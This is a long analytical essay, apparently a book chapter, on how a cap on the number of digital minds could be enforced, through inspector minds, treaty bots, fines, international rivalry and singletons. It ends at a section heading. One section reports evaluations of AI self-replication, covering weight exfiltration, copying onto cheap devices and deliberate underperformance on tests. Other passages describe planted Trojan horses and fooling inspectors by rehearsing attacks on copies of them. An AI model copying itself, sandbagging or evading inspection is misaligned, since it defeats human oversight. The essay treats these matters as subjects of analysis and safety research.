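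Baker and colleagues deal only with large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for months, partly to leave smaller users alone. This exemption could weaken a population cap. If 10,000 owners each ran a thousand brain-sized minds on a thousand chips, ten million minds would be outside the system. That might be tolerable under a cap of ten billion, but the number would grow as chips improved or minds became smaller.

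### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including private computers, because someone could create or abuse a mind there without outsiders noticing. They compare this oversight to child protection services.

Searching everybody's computers would normally destroy privacy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest having a digital mind do the searching. It would have full access to the machine, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its code could be open source, so the owner and the authority could both verify how it worked.

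The privacy of this arrangement depends mostly on how much the inspector can report. If it can report only "violation" or "no violation", a dishonest inspector could leak secrets only by raising false alarms, which the owner would notice. A written report containing evidence could hide much more leaked information. The authority could treat a report of "violation" as grounds for a second, court-supervised search, and allow evidence to leave the machine only then.

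A digital inspector can also work as fast as the minds it inspects. Human officials couldn't catch a copy that ran for only three hours, but an inspector that ran continuously on the same machine could check each new mind as it started.

If each visit used a new copy of an inspector, daily visits to a million computers would create 365 million minds a year. That is almost three times the 125 million births a year that a cap of ten billion allows when minds live for 80 years. Returning one inspector to its saved state after every visit would keep the official count down, but, as with new copies, no mind would remember the visit. The law would need to exempt inspectors and guard against owners labelling ordinary workers as inspectors.

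### Inspection teams from rival powers

An inspector that one government built would not reassure another. Shulman describes how two states that distrust each other could inspect together, assuming that each government is staffed by copies from a single superorganism.

1. Each state contributes copies of its own trusted mind to a joint team.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all of them can examine the information coming in.
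3. The team observes and tests the citizens of both states for violations of the treaty.
4. Any member can alert the outside world without the agreement of the others. Messages are short, which makes it hard to hide codes in them, and public.
5. At regular intervals, the members return to their saved states and forget what they have seen.

The independent alarm means a state can't silence the team by corrupting its own members. The resets prevent foreign inspectors from taking home what they learn in a state's weapons laboratories, which would otherwise make the state reluctant to let them in. Shulman thinks states could extend the scheme to many superorganisms and so build a global singleton.

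However, regular resets make long investigations impossible. A fraud that involves several small transfers over a year might look innocent on each visit. The team could keep a record that stays sealed between visits, but the record would then be worth stealing.

### How such inspectors could fail

Encryption is an obvious way to hide a mind, and Bostrom and Shulman expect wider use of cryptography to make some things easier to conceal. In ordinary computing, a machine has to decrypt a program to run it, so an inspector with full access can see a running mind even when the stored file is unreadable. Cryptographers have also found ways to compute on data that stay encrypted throughout, but these typically take thousands of times more computing. The copy in the earlier example earns 50,000 dollars a year and costs 1,000 to run, so hiding it this way would pay only if encryption multiplied the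 running cost by less than 50. Current methods are far too expensive for that, but a population limit would have to remain in force long after newer methods replace them.

Hidden flaws in the inspector are harder to rule out. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AIs that enforce agreements between rivals. If the two sides build a bot together, the more skilled side may plant a "Trojan horse", a concealed function that the other can't detect. Instead, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, but this fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough one.

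Publishing the code helps less than it would for ordinary software. Anyone could read the billions of numbers that make up a trained model or an emulation, but nobody yet knows how to use them to confirm that the mind would always report honestly. Publication also helps cheats, because they could download the inspector, try thousands of tricks on it in private and use one that worked on the real inspector. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone with exact copies of a mind can experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the same attack on the whole group. After its reset, the real inspector wouldn't remember any earlier attempts.

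Inspection teams with members from different lineages are a partial defence against deception. If a trick fools each of three inspectors 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, it fools all three once in a thousand attempts. Inspectors with similar training would probably share some weaknesses, so the real figure would be higher.

The surveillance could also give governments too much power. Shulman says that a government able to copy loyal officials could have one for every other resident, and could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to impose "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Searching a digital mind's computer is also more intrusive than searching a person's house, because the computer contains the mind's thoughts. Governments would be tempted to search for more than unlicensed copies, and an inspector that already sees everything would only need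 to be told what else to report. Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wages, gambling and drugs as matters that regulators may eventually want to police inside computers.

Baker and colleagues recommend several safeguards for their more limited system, including technology that keeps private data confidential. They also say that if a device can both monitor and stop a chip, several parties should have to approve its use. A population authority could adopt the same rule, and a law could fix the list of questions that inspectors may answer. These safeguards depend on institutions that the government can't easily capture, so they would offer little protection in a state that had already staffed its courts and police with copies of loyal officials.

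### Minds that copy themselves

An AI might also make unlicensed copies of itself without help from a person or firm. Researchers have begun to test whether current systems can do this.

The best-known government test is *RepliBench*, from the UK AI Security Institute. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on another machine and keeping them running there. The first five models tested posed no credible threat of copying themselves, but could do many of the steps involved. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best models' success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent in summer 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had found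 no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

The tests are more informative when models fail. The UK AI Security Institute reasons that a model that can't perform all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a model that can perform them all is certain to be able to replicate. A low score is reassuring only if the model tried its best. The institute found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, though a search of over 2,700 test transcripts found no model openly reasoning about doing so unprompted.

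Later work has tested the whole sequence. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, studied small models on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. These models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, larger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match the larger ones by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its usual rate.

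This is the most serious evidence against relying on hardware controls to limit copying. A chip register wouldn't include a television box, and an extra 10 watts in each of a million homes would be hard to distinguish from the power used by light bulbs. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double over days and say that it would be hard to shut down because it couldn't be switched off from one place. The number of poorly secured devices would still limit its size, so better security on cheap electronics would provide some of the control over small machines that a register provides over large ones. A model small enough to run on a television box also may not be the kind of mind a cap is meant to limit. But if software ever became efficient enough to run a humanlike mind on such a device, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough.

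### When a fine is large enough

Detection limits copying only if something unwelcome follows it. For a creator who wants money, the chance of punishment multiplied by its size has to exceed the gain. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors find an unlicensed copy in a given year, *F* the fine, *w* the copy's yearly wage and *c* its yearly running cost. Copying stops paying when

*qF* > *w* − *c*.

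If each copy earns $50,000 a year and costs $1,000 a year to run, its creator gains $49,000 a year, so the fine has to rise steeply as detection gets worse.

| Chance of finding a copy each year | Fine per copy needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 98,000 dollars |
| 10% | More than 490,000 dollars |
| 1% | More than 4.9 million dollars |

A fine of three years' wages, similar to the harsher fines in China, would deter copying only if inspectors found at least a third of unlicensed copies each year.

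Large fines fail when the offender can't pay them. Suppose someone with five million dollars makes 49 million a year by running a thousand unlicensed copies. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the total fine would have to be 490 million to cancel the expected profit, and the offender may have spent the profits or moved them abroad. It makes sense to hold the data centre's owner liable as well, because the owner has buildings and chips that the state can seize, and is in a better position than most to check what customers run. Fines may also fail against an AI that has copied itself onto strangers' devices, because it may have no owner and no money.

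Seizing hardware is a weak deterrent by itself. If the machine for one mind costs 4,000 dollars, an unlicensed copy earns that much in a month. Seizure stops the copying, which a fine doesn't, and it works against offenders who have no money. But one computer may house many minds, and seizing it would also stop the licensed ones unless the state first found them somewhere else to run.

### Creators who don't mind punishment

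Some creators don't copy for profit. A religious or political movement might want a billion more supporters and consider any fine worth paying. Members of a superorganism might not fear punishment at all. Shulman imagines a soldier willing to give her life for her country a hundred million times, provided that other copies can take up her projects. Such a mind would lose almost nothing it cares about by being punished, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

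Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming sanctions at a group's goals or at whoever created its members. Under a permit system, a lineage could lose two future permits for every unlicensed copy that inspectors found. A superorganism that wanted to grow would end up smaller by cheating if inspectors found more than half of its extra copies. The sanction wouldn't work on a group that cared only about a brief advantage, such as winning next month's election, or on one strong enough to ignore the authority.

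Taking permits from a whole lineage punishes members who did nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest this might be defensible because the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and closely related copies may be more alike than a person is to their younger self. This argument is convincing for only some copies. If a mind decides on Monday to break the law and makes a thousand copies of itself on Tuesday, all of them remember making the decision. A copy made the previous year doesn't remember it and had no chance to prevent it.

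### Pausing or deleting the copies

The authority also has to decide what happens to the copies it finds. It could let them keep running, which would make the cap meaningless if creators wanted more minds for their own sake. It could also save their states and pause them, or delete them.

The authority has to act quickly. If a court took six months to reach a decision while a lineage doubled every week, the lineage would grow 67 million times larger. But inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly accused one in ten thousand lawful minds each year, a population of ten billion would face a million false accusations annually. The authority should therefore start by pausing suspects, which it can undo, and hold the hearing afterwards. If it switches off chips, the remedy in the draft treaty, it should save the minds running on them first, because cutting the power could otherwise destroy them.

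Deleting an unlicensed copy may amount to killing it. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can survive being moved from one machine to another. On that view, a mind survives a shutdown if somebody later runs its saved state, and dies if nobody can. The case of an unlicensed copy is less clear because its original is usually still alive. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than personal identity. On this view, deleting a copy one minute after its creation destroys very little, since the original has everything but that minute. Deleting it after five years of separate life destroys relationships, skills and plans that no other mind has. Early detection therefore reduces the harm of enforcement as well as the number of copies.

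Many people reject Parfit's view, and a copy might too. A copy that cares about its own future won't find much comfort in knowing that someone similar will live on. An authority that deleted a million copies would risk killing a million individuals for an offence their creator committed.

Deleting an unlicensed copy also deters creators little more than pausing it. A profit-seeking creator loses the same income either way. Deletion is a worse threat only to creators who care about their copies, and using it against them would amount to holding the copies hostage. Its practical advantage is saving storage, which costs little compared with running a mind.

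A pause that never ends is hardly different from death, so the authority could revive paused minds as places became available. But if minds lived 10,000 years, a cap of ten billion would allow only a million new minds a year. Reviving a million unlicensed copies would use up a year's quota and make lawful applicants wait. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the saved states of early AIs that people may have to restrict for safety, so that a later society can compensate them. That approach would also suit unlicensed copies whose only offence was to exist, though what else they are owed depends on their rights.

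How the law treats unlicensed copies also affects detection. An unlicensed copy knows about the crime before anyone else, but if it expects to be deleted, it has a strong reason not to report it. The law could promise to let copies keep running if they report their creators. Creators who wanted more minds might then tell their copies to report them, so the authority should deduct each copy it allows to keep running from the creator's future permits.

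## Holding a limit when rival powers do not

A government can take permits away from a lineage under its own law, but it can't enforce its limits on a neighbouring state that refuses to restrict copying. Shulman expects such a neighbour to become dangerous quickly. If economies can double in perhaps a few weeks, a country that restricts copying gives up much growth, and one that doesn't could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their own limits to avoid falling behind. If they kept them, the unrestricted country could spread its practices as it grew richer, or disarm the others once its lead was large enough.

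The spread of farming is a precedent. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers. But farmland fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi calls this kind of result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The farmers won because there were more of them, and a state without a population cap would have the same advantage over a state with one.

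### How fast a small rival catches up

Suppose a rival starts at a fraction *s* of the capped power's size. If the rival's economy multiplies by *R* each year and the capped power's by *C*, the rival draws level after

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*R*/*C*) years.

A rival that starts at 1 per cent of the capped power's size and doubles every year catches up in 6.9 years if the capped power grows by 3 per cent a year. Three years later, the rival is about seven times as large.

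| Rival's starting size | Growing 10% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 6.9 years | 6.7 months |
| 0.01% | 140 years | 13.9 years | 13.3 months |
| 0.0001% | 210 years | 20.8 years | 20 months |

A rival's growth rate matters far more than its starting size. A rival that starts with a hundredth of the capped power's population but doubles every year will catch up in about seven years. Other states can influence the growth rate because minds need chips and electricity. If an embargo on advanced chips cut the rival's growth from 100 per cent a year to 10, the capped power would have about 48 years to respond instead of seven.

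An embargo has to start early. After three years, the rival is only 7 per cent of the capped power's size and may not look worth a confrontation. After five years, it is at 28 per cent and may be able to make its own chips.

Britain's industrial revolution shows that one country can pull ahead this way, though more slowly. By Assadi's figures, it took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country that has 15 per cent today, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95. That is a little high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same multiple would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75. That share would still be enough to dominate most rivals.

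A country with a small economy can still be powerful, however. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul with artillery. Similarly, a power that kept to the cap on copying and fell behind economically could still deter an attack, but a small state that refused the cap could also deter anyone who tried to impose it.

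### Why Bostrom thinks a limit needs a singleton

Bostrom makes an argument that doesn't depend on particular growth rates. A state can use taxes, subsidies and bans to decide which kinds of mind do well inside its borders. Unless those policies also happen to maximise its output, states without them will outgrow it, so the competition it has suppressed among its own citizens will continue between states.

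A government that expects to be overtaken if it keeps its limit may abandon the limit before that happens. In the example above, the capped power could work out in the first year that its rival would draw level in the seventh, so its cap might not last until then.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a firm alliance of the leading powers, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed.

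The least familiar form is a moral code that enforces itself. People who follow the code treat other followers better than outsiders, so once enough people have joined, everyone else is better off joining too. States that limited copying could do this by selling chips and energy only to one another. A state that refused would lose nearly all its possible trading partners if it had 1 per cent of the world economy, but would hardly be affected if it had half. So the code would have to become widespread before any large power rejected it.

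Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international institutions. He also expects better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, though wider use of cryptography might make central control harder. Assadi takes the trend seriously but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing global institutions also have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it can't use force.

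### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. States could agree to do the same if they coordinated strongly enough. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its competitors.

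Bostrom would count a firm enough alliance as a singleton, so he and Assadi disagree less than it seems about the first two options. The third is the real alternative to a singleton, because it requires no agreement.

Assadi turns the list into a calculation. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of those).

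Assadi gives no estimates. With made-up values of 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the product is 21 per cent. Three equal values would each have to be under 22 per cent to bring the product below 1 per cent, so anyone who dismisses the danger has to be confident that at least one condition will hold. The true figure could be higher than the product, because a world government might choose not to limit copying.

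One objection is that states already keep many rules that make them less competitive. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer and could make them more competitive. But he suspects that such rules survive partly because technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate them. If progress eventually slows, competition will have much longer to do so. Limiting copying would also put a country at a greater disadvantage, since it could lose its lead within seven years, whereas restricting nuclear power may only reduce its growth a little each year.

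### If power depends more on machines than on minds

Shulman's argument assumes that extra minds make a state much stronger. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned this in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, suggesting that the strongest state is the one with the best mix of people and machines. A state that spends too much on raising people has too little left to build machines, so it has to limit its population or risk conquest by a stronger state. Dai believed this was why China adopted its one-child policy.

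A simple model shows when this would work. Let a state's power be *M*^*a* × *N*^(1−*a*), where *M* is its spending on machines, *N* is its spending on minds and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The state is strongest when it spends a share *a* of its budget on machines and the rest on minds. The table compares two states with the same budget. One limits its minds and spends the savings on machines, and the other uses the best mix.

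| Share of budget best spent on minds | Power if the state has half the best number of minds | Power if the number of minds stays fixed while the budget grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 94% |
| 10% | 98% | 55% |
| 70% | 78% | 1% |

If a state would do best to spend only a tenth of its budget on minds, halving their number reduces its power by just 2 per cent. But even then, a fixed cap leads to a large loss of power as the economy grows. A cap that rose at the same rate as output would avoid this loss, and average income still wouldn't fall.

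The model separates minds from machines, which may be wrong. In one reply in the thread, Dai mentions a scenario from Shulman in which specialised AIs that nobody would consider sentient are the most efficient workers for most tasks. In that world a state could limit the number of minds with interests and still build as many workers as it liked. If the most productive AIs do have interests, the cap applies to the workers too, and restraint again puts the state at a disadvantage. Nobody knows which is true, and a state under pressure from rivals would have a strong motive to decide that its workers had no interests.

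Hanson replied that Dai needed to learn more growth theory, but didn't explain the error. Another reader guessed he meant that the typical individual, however many machines it owned, would spend nearly all the income from them on reproduction. Dai answered that once every available resource has an owner, a state with the best mix of minds and machines has to limit reproduction to avoid growing weaker, and in peacetime it can use its many machines to make consumer goods. This is a fair reply about states, and it doesn't depend on individuals wanting fewer copies. But it doesn't cover the earlier period, when some resources are still unclaimed and a state can grow by adding minds and machines together.

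Dai's list also includes three possibilities that have nothing to do with rival states: economic growth might have no limit, ideas might spread that divert people's effort from having children, or disease, war and disasters might keep numbers down. Hanson thought that present physics was good enough to estimate a limit on the economic value of each atom. He also asked why having children couldn't be a good way to spread ideas. That question is even harder to answer for digital minds, since a copy starts with all the beliefs of the original. Disasters could keep the survivors comfortable, but another reader noted that this would happen only because much of the population died before it could reproduce.

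### Staying safe behind a border

A capped state doesn't have to match its rival if the rival can't conquer it. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders of the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering. For thousands of years, farming peoples couldn't reach them because their ships weren't good enough. In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Dai lists a modern version, in which defensive technology or the threat of mutual destruction lets a nation, or even a family, limit its numbers and keep invaders and immigrants out.

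Hanson objected that this might keep the typical income high in the countries that limited their populations, but not worldwide. Suppose a capped state has a billion minds that each earn 50,000 dollars a year, and its neighbour has 100 billion that each earn 1,000. Across both states, the median income is 1,000 dollars and the mean is about 1,485. Dai accepted the point but replied that strong defences would still make a high worldwide median easier to reach, because most of the world could then adopt a limit and ignore the rest, whereas without such defences every nation would have to adopt one.

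Whether Hanson's objection matters depends on the purpose of the cap. A cap can keep a state's own safety net solvent as long as the state controls immigration, but if the goal is to prevent the creation of minds with bad lives, the cap only shifts their creation to other countries.

Deterrence may also fail against copies. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would not attack, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. But members of a superorganism might regard the loss as no worse than the routine deletion of copies. If the survivors had hardware and could double their numbers every month, they would restore their population in less than four months.

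A capped state would also need to keep up with military technology. Assadi notes that if one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the rest didn't, it might be able to conquer the world. A rival with a hundred times as many researchers would be more likely to make that discovery.

A reader of Dai's post proposed that states with limits could impose them on their neighbours, using nuclear weapons if necessary. The reader thought that people facing a tenfold fall in living standards might be willing to fight wars of extermination to prevent it. Imposing limits by force would solve the problem of an unrestricted neighbour, but it gives up the main attraction of a strong defence, which is that nobody has to fight over how others live. It also wouldn't work if defence were much stronger than attack.

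### Treaties that AIs could enforce

States sometimes restrain themselves without a world government. Assadi cites the worldwide agreement to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a much smaller example from the fishing town of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers there limited licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along one place every day. The fishers enforced the system by watching each other, without any outside authority.

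Copying minds is harder to restrain by agreement than using CFCs or taking another fisher's spot. A country might double its economy every year by copying minds, which no country could do by using CFCs. A state could also hide its extra minds, whereas a fisher who took somebody else's spot was easy to see.

States face a further difficulty even when they agree on the facts. Assadi describes two countries that both think the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid fighting by giving the first country 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from coming back for the rest. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A limit on copying creates the same problem when a rival without a limit is catching up. If the rival will draw level in seven years, it can promise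 to be peaceful afterwards, but the capped power cannot hold it to that promise and so has reason to attack while still ahead.

One remedy is to make each state hand over a deposit when it signs, which it loses if it cheats. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed this for climate treaties, since a country that breaks a treaty may also refuse to pay a fine. Suppose a state could gain 490 billion dollars a year by secretly running ten million copies, at 49,000 dollars of profit each. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding them within a year, the deposit would have to exceed 980 billion dollars. A fixed deposit would also deter a state less as its economy grew. If the economy doubled every year, a deposit equal to one year's output would be worth less than 1 per cent of yearly output after seven years. The treaty would have to require larger deposits as economies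 grew, and the deposits would have to be kept where the strongest member couldn't seize them.

A treaty bot might enforce the agreement if the signatories gave it control of the deposits and the supply of new chips. When it found that a state had exceeded its quota, it would pay that state's deposit to the other members and stop its chip deliveries, without waiting for a vote. This would keep members from overlooking a violation by a powerful friend. The signatories would also have to give the bot enough power to protect itself from a state that tried to disable it.

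They would also have to trust each other's engineering. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that would look harmless to expert judges but give wrong answers. The winning program changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass as a warhead. A state could then get credit for dismantling a warhead it had kept. A similar trick in a treaty bot might make a data centre with a million minds look like one with a thousand. The winning trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of correctness, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

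Advanced AIs may not cooperate much better than states do. Some writers expect them to, because each could show the others its code and prove that it would keep its word, but Assadi is rightly cautious about this. If future AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, their code may be about as hard for them to read and edit as our brains are for us. Technology that makes deception easier may also keep pace with technology that makes honesty easier to prove.

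Cryptography offers a more modest improvement. States often can't prove a fact without revealing something dangerous. The United States, for instance, might have trouble proving that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually make this possible. A state could use one to show that its declared minds were within the quota while keeping their work secret, but not to show that it had declared all of them.

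### Whether shared values could unite a whole civilisation

States would have less need for treaties if the minds running them shared the same goals. Shulman thinks emulations make a singleton easier to form, because governments staffed by copies of trusted minds could bind themselves together through joint inspection teams.

Hanson doubts that this would work on such a scale. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that both evolution and human organisations produce much stronger loyalty in small groups than in large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm's employees more closely than a nation's citizens. He gives two reasons to expect the same of emulations. First, parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances tend to develop different values, and finding and removing those differences may take a lot of resources.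 Second, people who share values can still coordinate badly. He expects copies of one highly trained worker to cooperate a bit better than strangers would, but sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

Hanson's evidence comes from creatures that nobody could reset to a saved state, so it can't rule out Shulman's method. Hanson's point about the method's drawbacks is stronger, because a government that kept resetting its officials would innovate less, and a rival that let its officials learn might overtake it.

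But a population limit needs far less agreement than exists within a superorganism. The leading powers would have to agree on a quota and on what to do about anyone who exceeded it, but they could still disagree about nearly everything else.

### How long such an order could last, and why Caplan fears it

A cap is useful only while someone enforces it, and no human government has lasted more than a small fraction of the time that digital minds might exist. Assadi notes that even a world government that survived for a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

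In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make institutions last far longer. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and because written instructions get lost or misread. AI systems needn't age, and they could store a detailed record of their goals in many places, correct any errors in it, and reset a system whose goals had drifted. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their claim is about what is technically possible. Rival powers would still have to agree to set up the institution, and they are likely to resist doing so.

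If an institution could last that long, a mistake in its founding would last too. Caplan has made this case against world government in general. Writing on Econlib (2008) about his essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes may help bring about this one.

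Caplan admits that the figure involves guesswork, but it implies a higher risk for anyone planning a world government, because a totalitarian world regime can't exist without one. If the chance of any lasting world government were 25 per cent, Caplan's estimate would imply a one-in-five chance that such a government would become totalitarian.

The main totalitarian regimes of the past didn't last long. In his notes on a draft of the essay for Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began to move towards a market economy after Mao's death. Rulers who ran as software might never die. Caplan also argues in the essay that the leaders of a world state could let science and the economy stagnate because there would be no other state to fall behind, and that it is easier to refuse all change than to judge which changes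 are dangerous.

Bostrom accepts much of this. When one state among many is badly run, its people can leave, other states can intervene, and the example of better-run countries can inspire reform. None of that would help people living under a bad singleton, which might also be permanently stable. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar point about people who "vote with their feet", and adds that voters already know too little about national governments to hold a world government to account. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies, though it could abolish them if it later turned bad.

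Assadi mentions a different worry of Hanson's in a footnote, that a world government without competitors might decay with age, as organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to. Decay would make a permanent tyranny less likely, but also a permanent population cap.

Giving the world authority a single task, such as counting minds and controlling chips, would only partly answer Caplan. A narrow mandate would make abuse easier to recognise. But to stop a great power from copying minds, the authority must be able to overpower it, or at least shut down its computers. With that much force, the authority could ignore the limits on its mandate unless its members kept some way to resist it.

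A treaty among several strong powers, each able to withdraw, would be safer in this respect. Assadi also suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting world government. But any member that can leave can also start copying, so the others would have to be ready to respond within a few years. The treaty would be less durable than a singleton, though the risk that the limit eventually fails may be more acceptable than the risk of a permanent tyranny.

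### Enforcing a limit between the stars

All these arrangements become harder once minds leave the solar system. No signal travels faster than light, so if a settlement 100 light years away breaks the rules, Earth can't learn of it for a century, and any response takes at least another century to arrive. If the settlement's population doubled every ten years, it would be about a thousand times larger when the news reached Earth and about a million times larger when a response sent at the speed of light arrived. If the response came on ships travelling at half that speed, the population would be about a billion times larger by the time they arrived.

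A faster-growing settlement would run out of energy before Earth heard anything. A star like the sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts. At 10 watts per mind, a settlement of a million minds that doubled every year could use all of that power in 65 years if it could build collectors quickly enough.

Bostrom says that a government of Earth isn't a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach. Shulman likewise thinks emulations would have to create a singleton before they spread through space, because it might be impossible afterwards.

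Bostrom proposes ensuring, before the ships leave, that every colonist has a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require all of a colonist's descendants to have the same desire. As technology improved, the checks on new colonists would become stricter, so that the chance of a defection would approach zero.

However, that chance also has to fall faster than the number of colonies grows. If each of a million colonies has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Suppose the number of colonies doubles each generation. If the risk for each colony halves each generation, the expected number of defections per generation stays constant, so a defection eventually becomes almost certain. If the risk instead falls to a quarter of its previous level each generation, the expected number of defections over all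 generations is only twice the number in the first. With 1,000 colonies and a one-in-a-million risk at the start, that total is 0.002.

A singleton would have no rivals, so it could also postpone distant colonisation until it was confident in its methods, as Bostrom suggests. States that were still competing couldn't wait, because the first to arrive would claim the best resources. Hanson has modelled this race, and both Bostrom and Shulman cite his result that the winners would be colonists who use nearly everything they find to spread faster.

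Distance might protect settlements that limit their populations as well as defectors. Assadi reports that some futurists expect defence to be easier than attack in space, and that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies unable to affect one another. Before then, a settlement that wanted few minds might survive by competing hard at first and enjoying its wealth once its borders were secure. It wouldn't need a large population to claim territory if machines without minds could do the work. But it would need to send those machines early, because any star it left unclaimed could go to a settlement with no limit.

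## Holding a limit against selection from within

A singleton, meaning one authority that governs every mind, has no rivals that could outgrow it. Even if it enforces a population limit fairly well, the limit could erode if minds that want more copies, or that vote for looser rules, leave more successors than the rest.

### Why appeals to conscience wear out

The mildest way to limit copying is to ask for restraint. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that moral appeals to have fewer children are self-defeating, because some people respond to them more readily than others. Those who respond have fewer children, and if children tend to share their parents' attitudes, a smaller share of each new generation responds. Hardin took the argument from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, who suggested that over hundreds of generations *Homo contracipiens*, the human who uses contraception,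 might give way to *Homo progenitivus*, the human who wants offspring.

The argument also holds if children learn their attitudes from their parents instead of inheriting them genetically, and it holds for copies, which start with all of their original's attitudes. If 1 per cent of minds ignore the appeal and double their number every day while the rest only replace themselves, they will outnumber the rest within a week, and the appeal will have failed.

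Hardin also thought that appeals to conscience treat people badly. Such appeals tell people that others will condemn them for refusing, while hinting that only a fool would show restraint when others don't. He preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that a majority imposes on everyone, itself included. People grumble about taxes but accept them, because voluntary taxes would reward those without a conscience. This is a good reason to prefer a law to an appeal, but a law also needs continuing support, and the successors of the majority that agreed to it may not agree.

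### How fast a rare type takes over

Suppose one mind in a million has a trait that leads it to leave 1 per cent more successors in each generation than other minds do. The ratio of its type to all others then grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation. If a type starts as a small share *p* of the population and has an advantage *s*, it reaches half the population after about

*t* = ln(1/*p*) / ln(1 + *s*) generations.

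Here that is about 1,390 generations, or 42,000 years for humans. If a generation lasts a day, it is less than four years.

| Advantage per generation | Generations needed | If a generation lasts 30 years | If it lasts a month | If it lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 | 42,000 years | 116 years | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 145 | 4,350 years | 12 years | 5 months |
| 100% | 20 | 600 years | 20 months | 20 days |

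A working cap slows selection. When the population is at its limit, a new mind has to wait for a vacancy, so a generation lasts about as long as an average life. If minds live 10,000 years, a type with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 14 million years to grow from one in a million to half the population. Even a type that doubles its share every generation takes 200,000 years. Long lives are therefore one of the best protections a limit can have, though they leave few places for new minds. The protection is weaker if the cap rises quickly. If the cap doubles every year, half of all places are new each year, and whoever fills them decides what most of the population is like.

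### How strongly people inherit the wish for children

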